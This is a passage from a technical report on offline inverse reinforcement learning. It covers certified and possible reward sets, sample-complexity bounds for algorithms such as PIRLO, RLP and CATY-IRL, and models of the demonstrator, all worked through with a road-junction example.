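Without data on the shortcut, the learner can certify the imitation reward and even a reward that penalizes arriving, but it can't certify the true reward or its exact opposite.

To measure how much not knowing $q$ matters overall, suppose we draw the four rewards independently from a bell curve centred on zero. If the learner knows $q$, half of the reward functions we draw fit, as before. If it knows nothing about $q$, it can confirm that three eighths fit and rule out another three eighths, but it can't decide about the remaining quarter.

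No method can shrink that quarter using these data. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are the tightest inner and outer bounds that anyone can learn from them. A larger inner set would have to include an uncertified reward, which fails under some dynamics $P'$ in the class. If $P'$ were the real dynamics, the recordings would look the same, so the method would still include that reward, wrongly. A smaller outer set also fails, because it leaves out a reward that might be feasible.

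Calling both the true reward and its opposite "possible" hides a large difference between them. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a score, which is how much less return the expert earns than the best policy under the candidate reward. A feasible reward scores 0. They note that when data cover only part of the environment, the score must also be made robust to the unknown dynamics.

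At the junction, as $q$ runs from 0 to 1, the score of the true reward never exceeds 1 point, while the score of its opposite can reach 9. A learner that tolerates a loss of 1 point could therefore accept the true reward without ever seeing the shortcut, and would still reject the opposite. With this tolerance, it would also accept other rewards that do not strictly fit.

### Why a certified reward never pays more for an untried action

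All the certified rewards in the table pay at least as much for the main road as for the shortcut. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when the learner has only demonstrations from a deterministic expert, meaning one who always takes the same action in a given state. Every certified reward then satisfies

$$r(s, \pi^E(s)) \;\ge\; r(s,a)$$

for every action $a$ in every state that the expert reaches. They call the result "a bitter lesson".

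To prove it, take a certified reward, a state $s$ on the expert's path, the expert's action $a^E$ there, and some untried action $a$. Since the reward fits under every $P'$ in the class, the expert's action must be at least as good as $a$ under every one of them:

$$r(s,a^E) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a^E)}\big[V(s')\big] \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P'(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

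Here $V(s')$ is the best return available from the next state under $P'$. Nobody has tried $a$, so the data are consistent with it leading anywhere, including where the expert's action leads. If it leads there, the two expectations cancel, which leaves $r(s,a^E) \ge r(s,a)$.

The full requirement can be stricter because the untried action might lead somewhere better than the expert's action does. The expert's action must earn a higher immediate reward, by at least the difference between the value of the best next state and the average value of the states the expert reaches. The reluctant driver values being stuck at 0 and being at the destination at −5. To be certified, this reward must therefore be at least 5 points higher for the main road than for the shortcut, and it is exactly 5 points higher.

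The restriction applies only to actions whose immediate reward is higher than that of the expert's action. Suppose there is also an untried detour with an immediate reward of −5. Under the true reward, this is lower than the main road's immediate reward, and the detour can't lead anywhere better than the destination, so the learner doesn't need any data on it. The shortcut prevents certification because its immediate reward is 1 point higher than the main road's.

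Much of human planning involves giving up something now for a later benefit. Consider a doctor who always prescribes a drug with unpleasant side effects because the untreated disease is worse. If the only records come from this doctor, they contain no untreated patients. A reward that penalizes the side effects but not doing nothing may be exactly what the doctor has in mind. But the learner can't confirm this, because the records don't rule out that untreated patients recover just as well.

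### Close to an instruction to imitate

According to Lazzati and colleagues, this restriction brings IRL closer to behavioural cloning and gives it cloning's limitations. The definition of the sub-feasible set supports this claim, because a certified reward makes the expert's policy optimal whatever the untried actions do. An agent trained on such a reward would therefore gain nothing by switching to the shortcut, even if it later found out that the shortcut always gets through.

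However, some certified rewards are closer to cloning than others. The "equal roads" reward in the table differs from the true one only in putting the main road at −1 instead of −2. It still gives 10 for arriving. If roadworks began to block the main road half the time, an agent with this reward would value that road at 4, and would switch to the shortcut if it had learned that $q$ was 0.95. An agent with the imitation reward would stay on the main road. The learner's choice of certified reward therefore matters a good deal, and certification doesn't help with that choice.

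The result is also not evidence against the true reward, which remains in the super-feasible set. A learner may still choose that reward for another reason, such as a prior belief that drivers care about arriving, but the recordings don't guarantee the choice.

### Knowing where the shortcut leads

The restriction on an action disappears once the learner knows what that action does. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the learner knows where an untried action leads, and this differs from where the expert's action leads, then some certified reward pays more immediately for the untried action:

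$$r(s,\pi^E(s)) < r(s,a)$$

We can construct one by finding a next state that is more likely after the expert's action than after the other, and making it valuable enough to outweigh the difference in immediate reward. At the junction, this state is the destination, which the driver reaches with probability 1 by the main road and 0.2 by the shortcut. Each point by which reaching the destination is better than being stuck gives the main road an advantage of 0.8 points. Under the true reward this advantage is 8 points, far more than the 1 point of immediate reward that the driver gives up by not taking the shortcut. So once the learner knows that $q = 0.2$, it can certify the true reward.

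If the two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, the restriction still applies but is harmless. The expert can't be choosing between them for what comes later, so the true reward must also be at least as high for the action the expert chooses.

The learner does not need an exact value of $q$ either. To certify the true reward, it only has to show that the shortcut fails at least one time in ten. If it found that $q$ was 0.95, it would have to rule out this reward, because a driver with this reward would have taken the shortcut.

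Anyone can supply the information about the environment. A tourist who wanders into the shortcut reveals as much about it as a local would, because the learner uses the tourist's trips to learn about the road, not anyone's preferences. Lazzati and colleagues also describe a setup with a single dataset, in which someone else acts and the data include what the expert would have done at each point. A driving lesson works like this if the instructor says which road they would have taken.

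Even so, knowing $q$ lets the learner certify more rewards but does not help it pick one. It certifies four of the six rewards in the table and rules out the other two, but it still cannot choose among the four, which is the ambiguity described in the previous section.

### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

Lazzati and colleagues tried these ideas on recordings of ten people driving in a simulator, which Likmeta and colleagues had published in 2021. The simulated highway had three lanes, and at each of 400 steps the driver could turn left, turn right or continue forward. To make the problem small enough for their method, Lazzati and colleagues reduced 25 traffic measurements to five coarse features, such as whether the lane ahead was free, which left 80 states.

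They treated each driver in turn as the expert and combined all ten drivers' recordings to form the behaviour data, so the data could include the consequences of actions that one driver avoided but another took. They then tested three rewards they had written by hand, using PIRLO, one of their two algorithms for estimating the sets from finite data.

| Reward tested | Certified | Possible | Ruled out |
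|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the driver's own actions | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Negative for a car ahead, an occupied right lane or a lane change | 0 | 6 drivers | 4 drivers |
| The same with its signs flipped | 0 | 0 | 10 drivers |

As we would expect from the junction example, the reward that just describes the driver's behaviour passes for everyone, but the reward that resembles a human motive is never certain. The method also ruled out the flipped reward every time, which is encouraging because the opposite of the true reward remained possible at our junction.

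However, the experiment is only an illustration. PIRLO also allows for sampling error, so a reward may not have been certified because there was too little data, rather than because nobody tried an action. Merging so many situations into 80 states made the drivers look more random than they were. Lazzati and colleagues also removed some samples in which the two datasets disagreed about where the expert's actions lead, and they report that the imitation-style reward would not have been certified if they had kept those samples.

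### Could the learner guess the missing consequences?

A person watching our driver would know that narrow lanes like the shortcut get blocked more often than main roads, which might be enough to put $q$ below 0.9. The proofs above, however, assume a finite table in which each action in each state has its own unrelated probabilities, so data on one road can't be used to learn about another.

Knowledge of how roads resemble one another would let the learner rule out members of the class $[P]$ and certify more rewards. The guarantee would then depend on that knowledge being right, and the learner can't check that from a dataset with no trips down the shortcut. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues study environments in which known features link the dynamics of different states and actions, but only for a learner that can explore. They leave the offline version to future work because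 their notion of coverage doesn't carry over.

### A driver who makes mistakes

The bitter lesson requires a deterministic expert, and few people are that consistent. A Boltzmann-rational driver gives every action some probability, so with unlimited recordings they eventually try everything any policy could reach. The demonstrations then also serve as behaviour data. With the last section's numbers ($\beta = 0.5$ and a gap of 7 points), the driver takes the shortcut on about 29 trips in 1,000 and gets through on about 6 of them, which is enough to show that $q$ is well below 0.9.

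But the learner can't assume this driver is optimal. An optimal driver would use both roads only if they were equally good. Under the true reward they are 7 points apart, so a learner that assumed optimality would rule the true reward out. Lazzati and colleagues note that human demonstrators may well be suboptimal, and for this case they define a second feasible set, which contains the rewards under which the expert's loss, compared with the best policy, lies in a known range. Our driver loses about 0.2 points per trip on average, so the true reward belongs to the set if the range is 0 to 0.5. The learner has to get that range from a source other than the recordings.

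Mistakes also help only with the actions that people take by mistake. If a driver sometimes confuses the main road with the detour but never turns into the shortcut, $q$ remains as uncertain as before.

If the demonstrator sometimes takes every action by mistake, the learner can see the consequences of each one given enough demonstrations, but it can need a very large number. The learner would wait about 34 trips on average for the driver's first shortcut, and it has a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trips. If the shortcut were worse by 20 points instead of 7, the same driver would take it about once in 22,000 trips, so the data are scarcest on the worst actions. Data are also scarce for situations that arise only after several mistakes. If each mistake is as rare as the driver's shortcut, a situation that takes two in a row comes up about once in 1,160 trips, and one that takes three about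 once in 40,000.

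## How many demonstrations are needed, and what do they buy?

So far, this report has assumed that the learner has unlimited recordings. With a finite number, its estimates contain errors, and an unlucky sample can mislead it completely. Theorists therefore guarantee only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the answer lies within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the correct one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, at least 95% of datasets drawn in the same way must lead the algorithm to an answer within 0.1 of the correct one. An algorithm that can meet this guarantee for any choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, and its sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to do so.

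In IRL, the answer is a set of rewards. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require an estimated feasible set $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ to satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}, \widehat{\mathcal{R}}) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. If this is at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated set contains a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the driver's true reward. But it also contains rewards within $\varepsilon$ of the zero reward and of the reluctant driver's reward, and the guarantee doesn't help the learner choose among them. Even with zero error, the learner would have only the exact feasible set, with all the ambiguity that remains under unlimited data.

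Metelli and colleagues leave open what their guarantee implies for a single reward that an algorithm selects from the set. Like the other reward-learning bounds in this section, theirs limits the error across a set of rewards but not the distance between the reward the learner chooses and the true one.

### Situations that never come up

Suppose a fallen tree closes the main road on 1% of days, and the driver then waits for someone to clear it. The learner can't know this unless the recordings include such a day. The chance that $n$ recorded trips all miss it is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. In general, if a state turns up in a share $\rho$ of demonstrations, the learner needs

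$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

demonstrations to see it at least once with probability $1-\delta$. For small $\rho$ and 95% confidence, this is roughly $3/\rho$, so a state that turns up once in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips. Seeing every rare state is harder than seeing a particular one. If there are 100 states that each turn up in 1% of trips, 757 trips are enough to see all of them with 95% probability.

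Missing a rare state usually lowers the learner's average score only slightly. If the learner misjudges what to do on one trip in 100, and the mistake loses at most 10 points, the average loss is at most 0.1 points per trip. But even a small average loss may be unacceptable if the rare situation is a child running into the road.

Rare actions cause the same problem. When a demonstrator is more reliable, the learner finds out less about the alternatives from the demonstrations. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver has $\beta = 1$, double the value in earlier sections. The main road is worth 7 points more than the shortcut, so the driver is $e^7$, or about 1,097, times as likely to take it. The driver therefore takes the shortcut about once in 1,100 trips, and the learner needs about 3,300 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With $\beta = 0.5$, the learner needed only about 100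 trips.

### From a sighting to a verdict

Seeing the shortcut once doesn't settle much. To certify the true reward, the learner has to show that the shortcut gets through with probability $q$ of at most 0.9. One standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to fall below the true probability. With 95% confidence, after $n$ trips down the shortcut,

$$q \le \text{observed share} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

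| Shortcut trips | Arrivals | Observed share | Margin | Upper limit on $q$ | True reward certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.04 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.92 | No |

With Hoeffding's inequality, one arrival in three trips gives an upper limit above 1, which is uninformative. One arrival in five is enough to certify the reward. The inequality is cautious, because an exact calculation for one arrival in three gives an upper limit of about 0.86, which would already certify the reward. Theorists accept the looser limits because simple inequalities are easier to extend to many states and actions at once.

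As the last row shows, more trips are needed when the answer is closer to the threshold. If the observed share is 0.8, the margin has to shrink below 0.1, which takes 150 trips. At 0.89, it has to shrink below 0.01, which takes about 15,000. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data, which is why $1/\varepsilon^2$ appears in nearly every bound below.

The counts above include only trips down the shortcut, so the number of recordings needed depends on how often the driver takes it. For a 95% chance of getting five shortcut trips, the learner needs about 10,000 recordings if they all come from the driver with $\beta = 1$, but only 16 if they all come from a driver who tosses a coin at the junction.

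### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to design two algorithms for the offline setting with two datasets. Both estimate the sub-feasible set of certified rewards and the super-feasible set of rewards that the data don't rule out.

The simpler algorithm, IRLO, works as follows:

1. It lists every state in the expert's recordings, at each step of the trip, and notes which action the expert took there. Since it assumes a deterministic expert, one observation per state is enough.
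2. It lists every state and action in the behaviour data and counts where each led. The share of times that an action led to a state becomes the estimated probability.
3. It computes the two sets as if these estimates were exact.

A program cannot list an infinite set of rewards, so in practice IRLO takes a candidate reward and tests whether it belongs to the set. It computes the highest and lowest value each action could have, given that untried actions might lead anywhere, and then compares the expert's action with the others.

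The bound on the number of expert recordings has the same form as the missed-state formula above, with $\rho$ as the probability of the rarest situation on the expert's path. The expert is assumed to be deterministic, so one observation of a state is enough to learn what the expert does there, and the bound doesn't depend on the target accuracy $\varepsilon$. The behaviour data are used to estimate probabilities, so the number of behaviour trips needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

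IRLO's weakness is that it treats its estimates as exact. Suppose the true value of $q$ is 0.92, so the true reward from our example doesn't fit the driver. There is a 22% chance that at least one of three recorded shortcut trips fails. If that happens, IRLO estimates $q$ at two thirds or less and wrongly certifies the reward.

PIRLO avoids this through pessimism, which here means widening the range of possibilities wherever the data are thin. Instead of one estimate of the dynamics, it keeps a confidence set. This contains all dynamics that differ from the observed shares by no more than a margin, and the margin shrinks as an action's count rises. PIRLO also excludes dynamics in which the expert's action leads to a state that the expert never reached. It then makes two comparisons at each state on the expert's path:

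- It certifies the reward if the *lowest* possible value of the expert's action is at least the *highest* possible value of every other action.
- It rules the reward out if, somewhere on the path, even the highest possible value of the expert's action is below the lowest possible value of another.

In all other cases, the reward stays undecided. At the junction, the main road is worth 8 under the true reward. After one arrival in five, the shortcut is worth at most −1 + 7.5 = 6.5, so the reward passes. After one in three it could be worth anything from −1 to 9, so the reward stays undecided. To rule the reward out, the learner would need something like 150 arrivals in 150 trips, which puts $q$ just above 0.9. (These figures use Hoeffding's margin. PIRLO's own margin is different, but it works in the same way.)

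The resulting property, which Lazzati and colleagues call inclusion monotonicity, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward in the estimated inner set is feasible and every feasible reward is in the estimated outer set. An algorithm could satisfy this trivially by returning an empty inner set and an outer set that contains every reward. They therefore also prove that, given enough data, PIRLO's two sets come within $\varepsilon$ of the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets.

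The drawback is an extra term in the sample complexity. It grows with the sixth power of the number of steps $H$, so doubling $H$ multiplies the term by 64. The highway recordings described in the previous section had 400 steps, and $400^6$ is about $4 \times 10^{15}$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for ten drivers. The test's running time grows like $HS^2A\log S$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions, which is manageable for a problem with 80 states and 3 actions. Lazzati and colleagues did not prove a lower bound, so it isn't clear from their work whether the sixth power is inherent to the problem or comes only from their proof.

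### RLP and the use of underestimates

Zhao and colleagues aimed instead to produce rewards that are safe to train on. In their setting, as in the driving lesson of the previous section, someone else acts and the expert gives feedback at each state. The expert either names the action they would have taken or says whether the action taken is one they use.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), starts from the formula for feasible rewards, with its state values $V$ and penalties $A$. It replaces the unknown quantities with estimates from the data and subtracts a further penalty $b$:

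$$\hat r(s,a) = V(s) - \widehat{\mathbb{E}}[V(s')] - A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{expert avoids } a] - b(s,a)$$

The penalty $b$ is large for actions with few observations and largest for actions with none. For example, suppose that under the true reward, $V$ is 8 at the junction, 10 at the destination and 0 when stuck, and $A = 7$ for the shortcut. The shortcut's immediate reward is then $8 - 10q - 7$, which is −1 when $q = 0.2$. If the data contain three shortcut trips, all three fail about half the time. The estimate of $q$ is then 0, and without the penalty the shortcut's estimated reward would be 1, which is 2 points too high. Zhao and colleagues choose $b$ so that, with high probability, no estimated reward exceeds the real one with the same $V$ and $A$.

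Underestimates do less harm than overestimates because an agent seeks out whatever looks best. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the real reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the best under the estimate $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$, and the two give nearly the same return along the path of $\pi^*$, then

$$J(\hat\pi; r) \;\ge\; J(\hat\pi; \hat r) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*; r) - \varepsilon$$

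The first step holds because the estimate is never too high. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the estimate, and the third because the estimate is close along the path of $\pi^*$. So training on the estimate loses at most $\varepsilon$. The estimate can be far too low off that path without affecting this bound. But if it is too high in even one place, $\hat\pi$ may go there, and the first step fails.

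The learner therefore doesn't need good data on everything. It needs data on the path of at least one good policy. The concentrability coefficient, $C^*$, measures how well a dataset meets this need. It compares how often the policy of interest takes each action in each state with how often the behaviour policy does, and then averages the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h,s,a} \frac{d^{\,\text{eval}}_h(s,a)}{d^{\,b}_h(s,a)} \le C^*$$

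Here $d_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. If we evaluate the main road using the coin-tosser's data, the ratio at the junction is 1/0.5 = 2. If we evaluate the shortcut using data from the driver with $\beta = 1$, the ratio is about 1,100. If the behaviour policy never takes the shortcut, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. If we evaluate the expert's policy using the expert's own recordings, every ratio is 1.

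For the whole feasible set, RLP needs on the order of $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ trips, ignoring logarithmic factors. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2SC^*\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring powers of $H$, the two bounds match only if there are at least as many actions as states, so RLP's bound is nearly optimal, as they describe it, only in that case. Most problems have far more states than actions. With 80 states and 3 actions, the bounds differ by a factor of about 27, in addition to the factor of $H^2$.

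The upper bound resembles the one for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder in this sense. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the choice of $V$ and $A$. RLP produces one reward for every such choice, and ordinary reinforcement learning has no equivalent step.

### Which set should the learner aim for?

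Lazzati and colleagues object to RLP's requirement that the expert be optimal in every state. They also argue that, with partial data, its rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. The imitation reward makes the expert exactly optimal without such coverage, so RLP seems to require too much of the data if it needs good coverage just to get near this result.

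Zhao and colleagues published before Lazzati and colleagues and were objecting to earlier work, but one of their objections also applies to Lazzati and colleagues' use of Hausdorff distance to compare sets of rewards. Under this measure, each reward in one set only needs some close neighbour in the other. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the real and estimated rewards that have the same $V$ and $A$, and they prove that their measure is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance and sometimes larger. They also criticise measures that require accurate values in every state, including states that no policy can reach, because only a learner with a simulator could hope to achieve this.

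Both objections are sound, but they matter for different tasks. Someone who already has a candidate reward, perhaps one written by hand, needs a reliable way to check it, which PIRLO provides. Someone who wants to train an agent needs a reward that won't lead the agent outside the data, which RLP provides for any $V$ and $A$. When there is no data on the shortcut, the two methods also lead to similar behaviour. RLP gives the shortcut the maximum penalty, so an agent trained on its reward gains nothing by leaving the main road. The same is true of an agent trained on a reward that PIRLO certifies.

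### With a simulator or a chance to explore

How much of this cost comes from the fixed dataset? Metelli and colleagues studied the easier case in which the learner has a simulator. They proved that every algorithm needs at least order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big)$$

queries in the worst case, even if it already knows the expert's policy. A very plain method, US-IRL, matches this up to logarithmic factors. It samples every action in every state equally often until the margins of error are small enough.

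The proof uses two kinds of hard problem. In the first, every action at a state leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, except for one action that is very slightly better. The learner has to find that action, like one slightly biased coin among $A$ coins, because a feasible reward must compensate for its advantage. In the second, each action slightly shifts the probabilities of $S$ possible next states in one of exponentially many patterns. The learner has to identify the pattern, which accounts for the extra factor of $S$. It needs the whole distribution over next states because it has to be prepared for every reward, whereas with a known reward it would only need to know how good the next state is on average.

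Estimating a set therefore takes much more data than testing one candidate. If we treat the junction as a problem with two steps, three states and two actions, and set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the US-IRL formula allows at least 287,000 queries. Five shortcut trips were enough to certify the true reward. Some of this difference is slack in the formula, but much of it comes from estimating the whole set of rewards at once.

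Metelli and colleagues show that considering only simple rewards, such as those that depend on the state and not the action, can make the set of feasible rewards harder to estimate rather than save data. Suppose one road gets through exactly half the time and the driver takes another, which gets through slightly more than half the time. If only the outcome matters, the driver must like arriving at least as much as getting stuck. If the chosen road instead gets through slightly less than half the time, the driver must like getting stuck at least as much as arriving. A tiny error in the estimated dynamics can therefore reverse which preference the feasible rewards allow. When rewards can also depend on the action, a small adjustment to the reward for taking the road compensates for the error, and the set changes only a little. Metelli and colleagues add that this is a problem with recovering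 the feasible set through estimated dynamics, and doesn't show that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general.

A learner that can explore but has no simulator falls in between. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm for this case called Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE). RLE first explores without using a reward, to find a policy that reaches as much of the environment as possible, then collects data with that policy and runs RLP on that data. The table compares the worst-case sample sizes for a fixed $\delta$, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the table, $\rho$ is the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy takes one of the expert's actions on the expert's path.

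| Access | Algorithm | Samples | What counts as a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | IRLO | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, plus enough to see every covered action | Behaviour trip |
| Fixed dataset | PIRLO | As for IRLO, plus $H^6S/(\rho\,\varepsilon^2)$ | Behaviour trip |
| Fixed dataset | RLP | $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ | Trip with expert feedback |
| Exploration | RLE | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | Trip with expert feedback |
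| Simulator | US-IRL | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | One query |

The rows measure error in different ways, so they aren't a ranking. RLP and RLE are the most comparable, and they differ in only one factor, which is $C^*$ for the offline learner and $A$ for the exploring learner. At the junction, $A$ is 2, while $C^*$ is 1,100, or infinite if nobody ever took the shortcut. An exploring learner can arrange its own coverage, while an offline learner is limited to the dataset's coverage. RLE's guarantee is also stronger because it covers every policy, not just one.

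However, the theorem for RLE applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}$. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, this is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$, far more precision than anyone would want. The rate therefore describes how the number of samples needed grows as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, but it is little help in estimating how many a realistic project would need.

### A million junctions

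All these bounds grow with the number of states. This is acceptable for a single junction, but not for a car whose state includes its speed, its position and the traffic around it. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles large state spaces by assuming structure. In a linear MDP, for instance, the rewards and the dynamics are both linear functions of $d$ known features, and the amount of data needed depends on $d$ instead of the number of states.

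In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't help a learner estimate the feasible set. Their example, translated to driving, is a city with a million junctions. At each one, the driver chooses between a main road and a shortcut, and then the trip ends. The learner knows that the reward for the shortcut is 0 and that the reward for the main road is the same number $\theta$, between −1 and 1, at every junction, so the only unknown in the reward is $\theta$.

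If the driver takes the main road at every junction, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the driver takes the shortcut at one junction and the main road at all the others, the main-road choices rule out negative values of $\theta$ and the shortcut rules out positive ones. This leaves only the zero reward, $\theta = 0$. Because one exception can change the feasible set this much, the learner can't be sure of the set until it has checked every junction, even if there are a million. The result also holds for suboptimal experts whose loss lies in a known range. It qualifies the view that IRL is not much harder than reinforcement learning, which holds when the learner can list all the states, but not for feasible sets when there are too many to list.

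The collapse looks unreasonable, since a driver who takes the main road at 999,999 junctions obviously doesn't hate main roads. The feasible set ignores this because a reward either fits exactly or doesn't fit at all. Lazzati and colleagues respond with the graded score introduced in the previous section:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi^E}(r)$$

This is how much less return the expert gets than the best policy if the reward is $r$. If one junction in a million is an exception and every junction is equally likely, $\theta = 1$ has a score of one millionth. A learner that overlooks the exception gets the score wrong by only one millionth.

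Their algorithm CATY-IRL, for learners that can explore, estimates a candidate reward's score in two parts. It estimates the expert's return by averaging the candidate reward over the expert's recorded trips. It also explores the environment beforehand, without using a reward, so that it can later compute the best possible return for any candidate. The difference between the two returns is the estimated score, and CATY-IRL accepts the reward if this is below a threshold. If all its estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the real scores, lowering the threshold by $\varepsilon$ ensures that it accepts no reward it should reject, and raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$ ensures that it rejects none it should accept.

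In a linear MDP, the amount of exploration is of order $H^5d(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. Without linear structure, it is of order $H^3SA(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$.

The offline version, CATY-OFF-IRL, has to allow for unknown dynamics, so Lazzati and colleagues adapt the score much as they adapted the feasible set. The adapted score can be useful where the strict test is inconclusive. After 80 arrivals in 100 shortcut trips, $q$ could be as high as 0.92, so the strict test leaves the true reward undecided. Even at that value, the shortcut is worth only about 8.22 points against the main road's 8, so the driver gives up at most about 0.22 points per trip, which most people would call a good fit.

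However, the sample complexity of CATY-OFF-IRL still grows with the number of states, $S$. It is of order $H^4\log\frac{1}{\delta}\,(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/(\varepsilon^2 d_{\min})$, where $d_{\min}$ reflects how well the dataset covers the environment. CATY-OFF-IRL doesn't yet have a version for linear MDPs, so the main benefit of the graded score isn't available in the offline setting, where saving data matters most.

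The score also depends on the units of the reward. With $q = 0.2$, the opposite of the true reward scores 7, which is a bad fit. Dividing that reward by 100 lowers its score to 0.07, although it still describes someone who wants to get stuck. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if all candidates use the same scale. The zero reward scores 0 on any scale, so a graded test doesn't reduce the ambiguity described earlier. The test is designed to accept a somewhat larger set of rewards so that it needs less data.

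### Asking the expert along the way

An offline learner also can't ask the expert about situations the learner itself gets into. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for imitation, where the goal is only to match the expert's reward, in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*.

Asking the expert questions was traditionally thought to stop small mistakes from building up over a long task. In 2024, Dylan Foster and others showed that plain behavioural cloning does just as well if the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly. Viano and colleagues therefore looked at learners that can't represent the policy but can represent the expert's action values. Representing the values is often easier because they don't depend on arbitrary habits, such as which of two equally good roads a driver prefers on which day.

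Interaction makes a large difference for these learners. The algorithm OVI works through the task one step at a time. It follows the policy learned so far, queries the expert for actions in the states it reaches, and searches for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every candidate value function. The number of queries depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the number of states.

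No offline algorithm can match this. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which any offline algorithm needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states divided by $\varepsilon$, even though the learner knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates. A learner that relies on values may match the expert's return by a different route and reach states that the recordings don't cover. In these problems, OVI succeeds with a single question in a state that the expert would not have visited.

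They also tested the idea on four standard control tasks, with ten expert trajectories for the offline methods and ten rounds of questions for the interactive ones. Behavioural cloning did well when the learner's neural network was as large as the expert's. With smaller networks, cloning got worse, but OVI still did well.

Viano and colleagues construct other two-step problems in which the learner knows the true reward exactly from the start. Even if it can explore and question the expert, the learner still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by $\varepsilon$, because it knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

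## Can assumptions about the demonstrator single out the true reward?

Suppose a learner is given 1,000 recorded trips, 29 of them down the shortcut, and information about where both roads lead. To infer anything about the driver's reward, it also needs a model of the demonstrator, an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. The same data lead to very different conclusions under different models.

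| Assumption about the driver | How much more the main road is worth |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 0.5$ | 7 |
| Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ | 3.5 |
| Optimal, except for a coin toss on 6% of trips | Any positive amount |
| Loses at most 0.5 points per trip on average | Between −0.5 and 17 |

The last assumption, bounded suboptimality, is the weakest, and it even allows the shortcut to be slightly better.

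Maximum causal entropy is the model, mentioned earlier, of an expert who also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write it as

$$\pi^E = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the bonus. At a single junction, $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the Boltzmann-rational model. On longer trips the two models differ, because the bonus makes places with more options more attractive. With $\lambda = 2$, a maximum-entropy driver would give up to 1.4 points to reach a junction with two equally good roads instead of a single road of the same value, while a Boltzmann-rational driver would give up nothing.

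Even a correct model leaves many rewards that fit, so a method also needs a rule for choosing one of them.

### Rules for choosing one reward

The maximum-margin rule, which Ng and Russell used, picks the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. Suppose each of the four rewards at the junction must lie between −10 and 10, and the driver always takes the main road. The rule then gives 10 to the main road and the destination, and −10 to the shortcut and being stuck. Under this reward, the main road is worth 20 and the shortcut 0 even if the city clears the shortcut, so an agent trained on it never switches to the shortcut.

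Maximum-entropy methods choose the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. Rewards that predict the same actions tie, so the choice between them depends on how the learner restricts the reward. For example, if the learner assumes that only arriving matters, 29 shortcuts in 1,000 trips imply a reward of 8.75 for arriving (with $\beta = 0.5$), which is close to the true 10. But this reward omits the penalty for taking each road, so once the shortcut is clear, an agent trained on it has no preference between the two roads.

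A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, $P(r)$, which gives the probability of each reward before it sees any data, and updates it by

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; P(\mathcal{D} \mid r)\,P(r)$$

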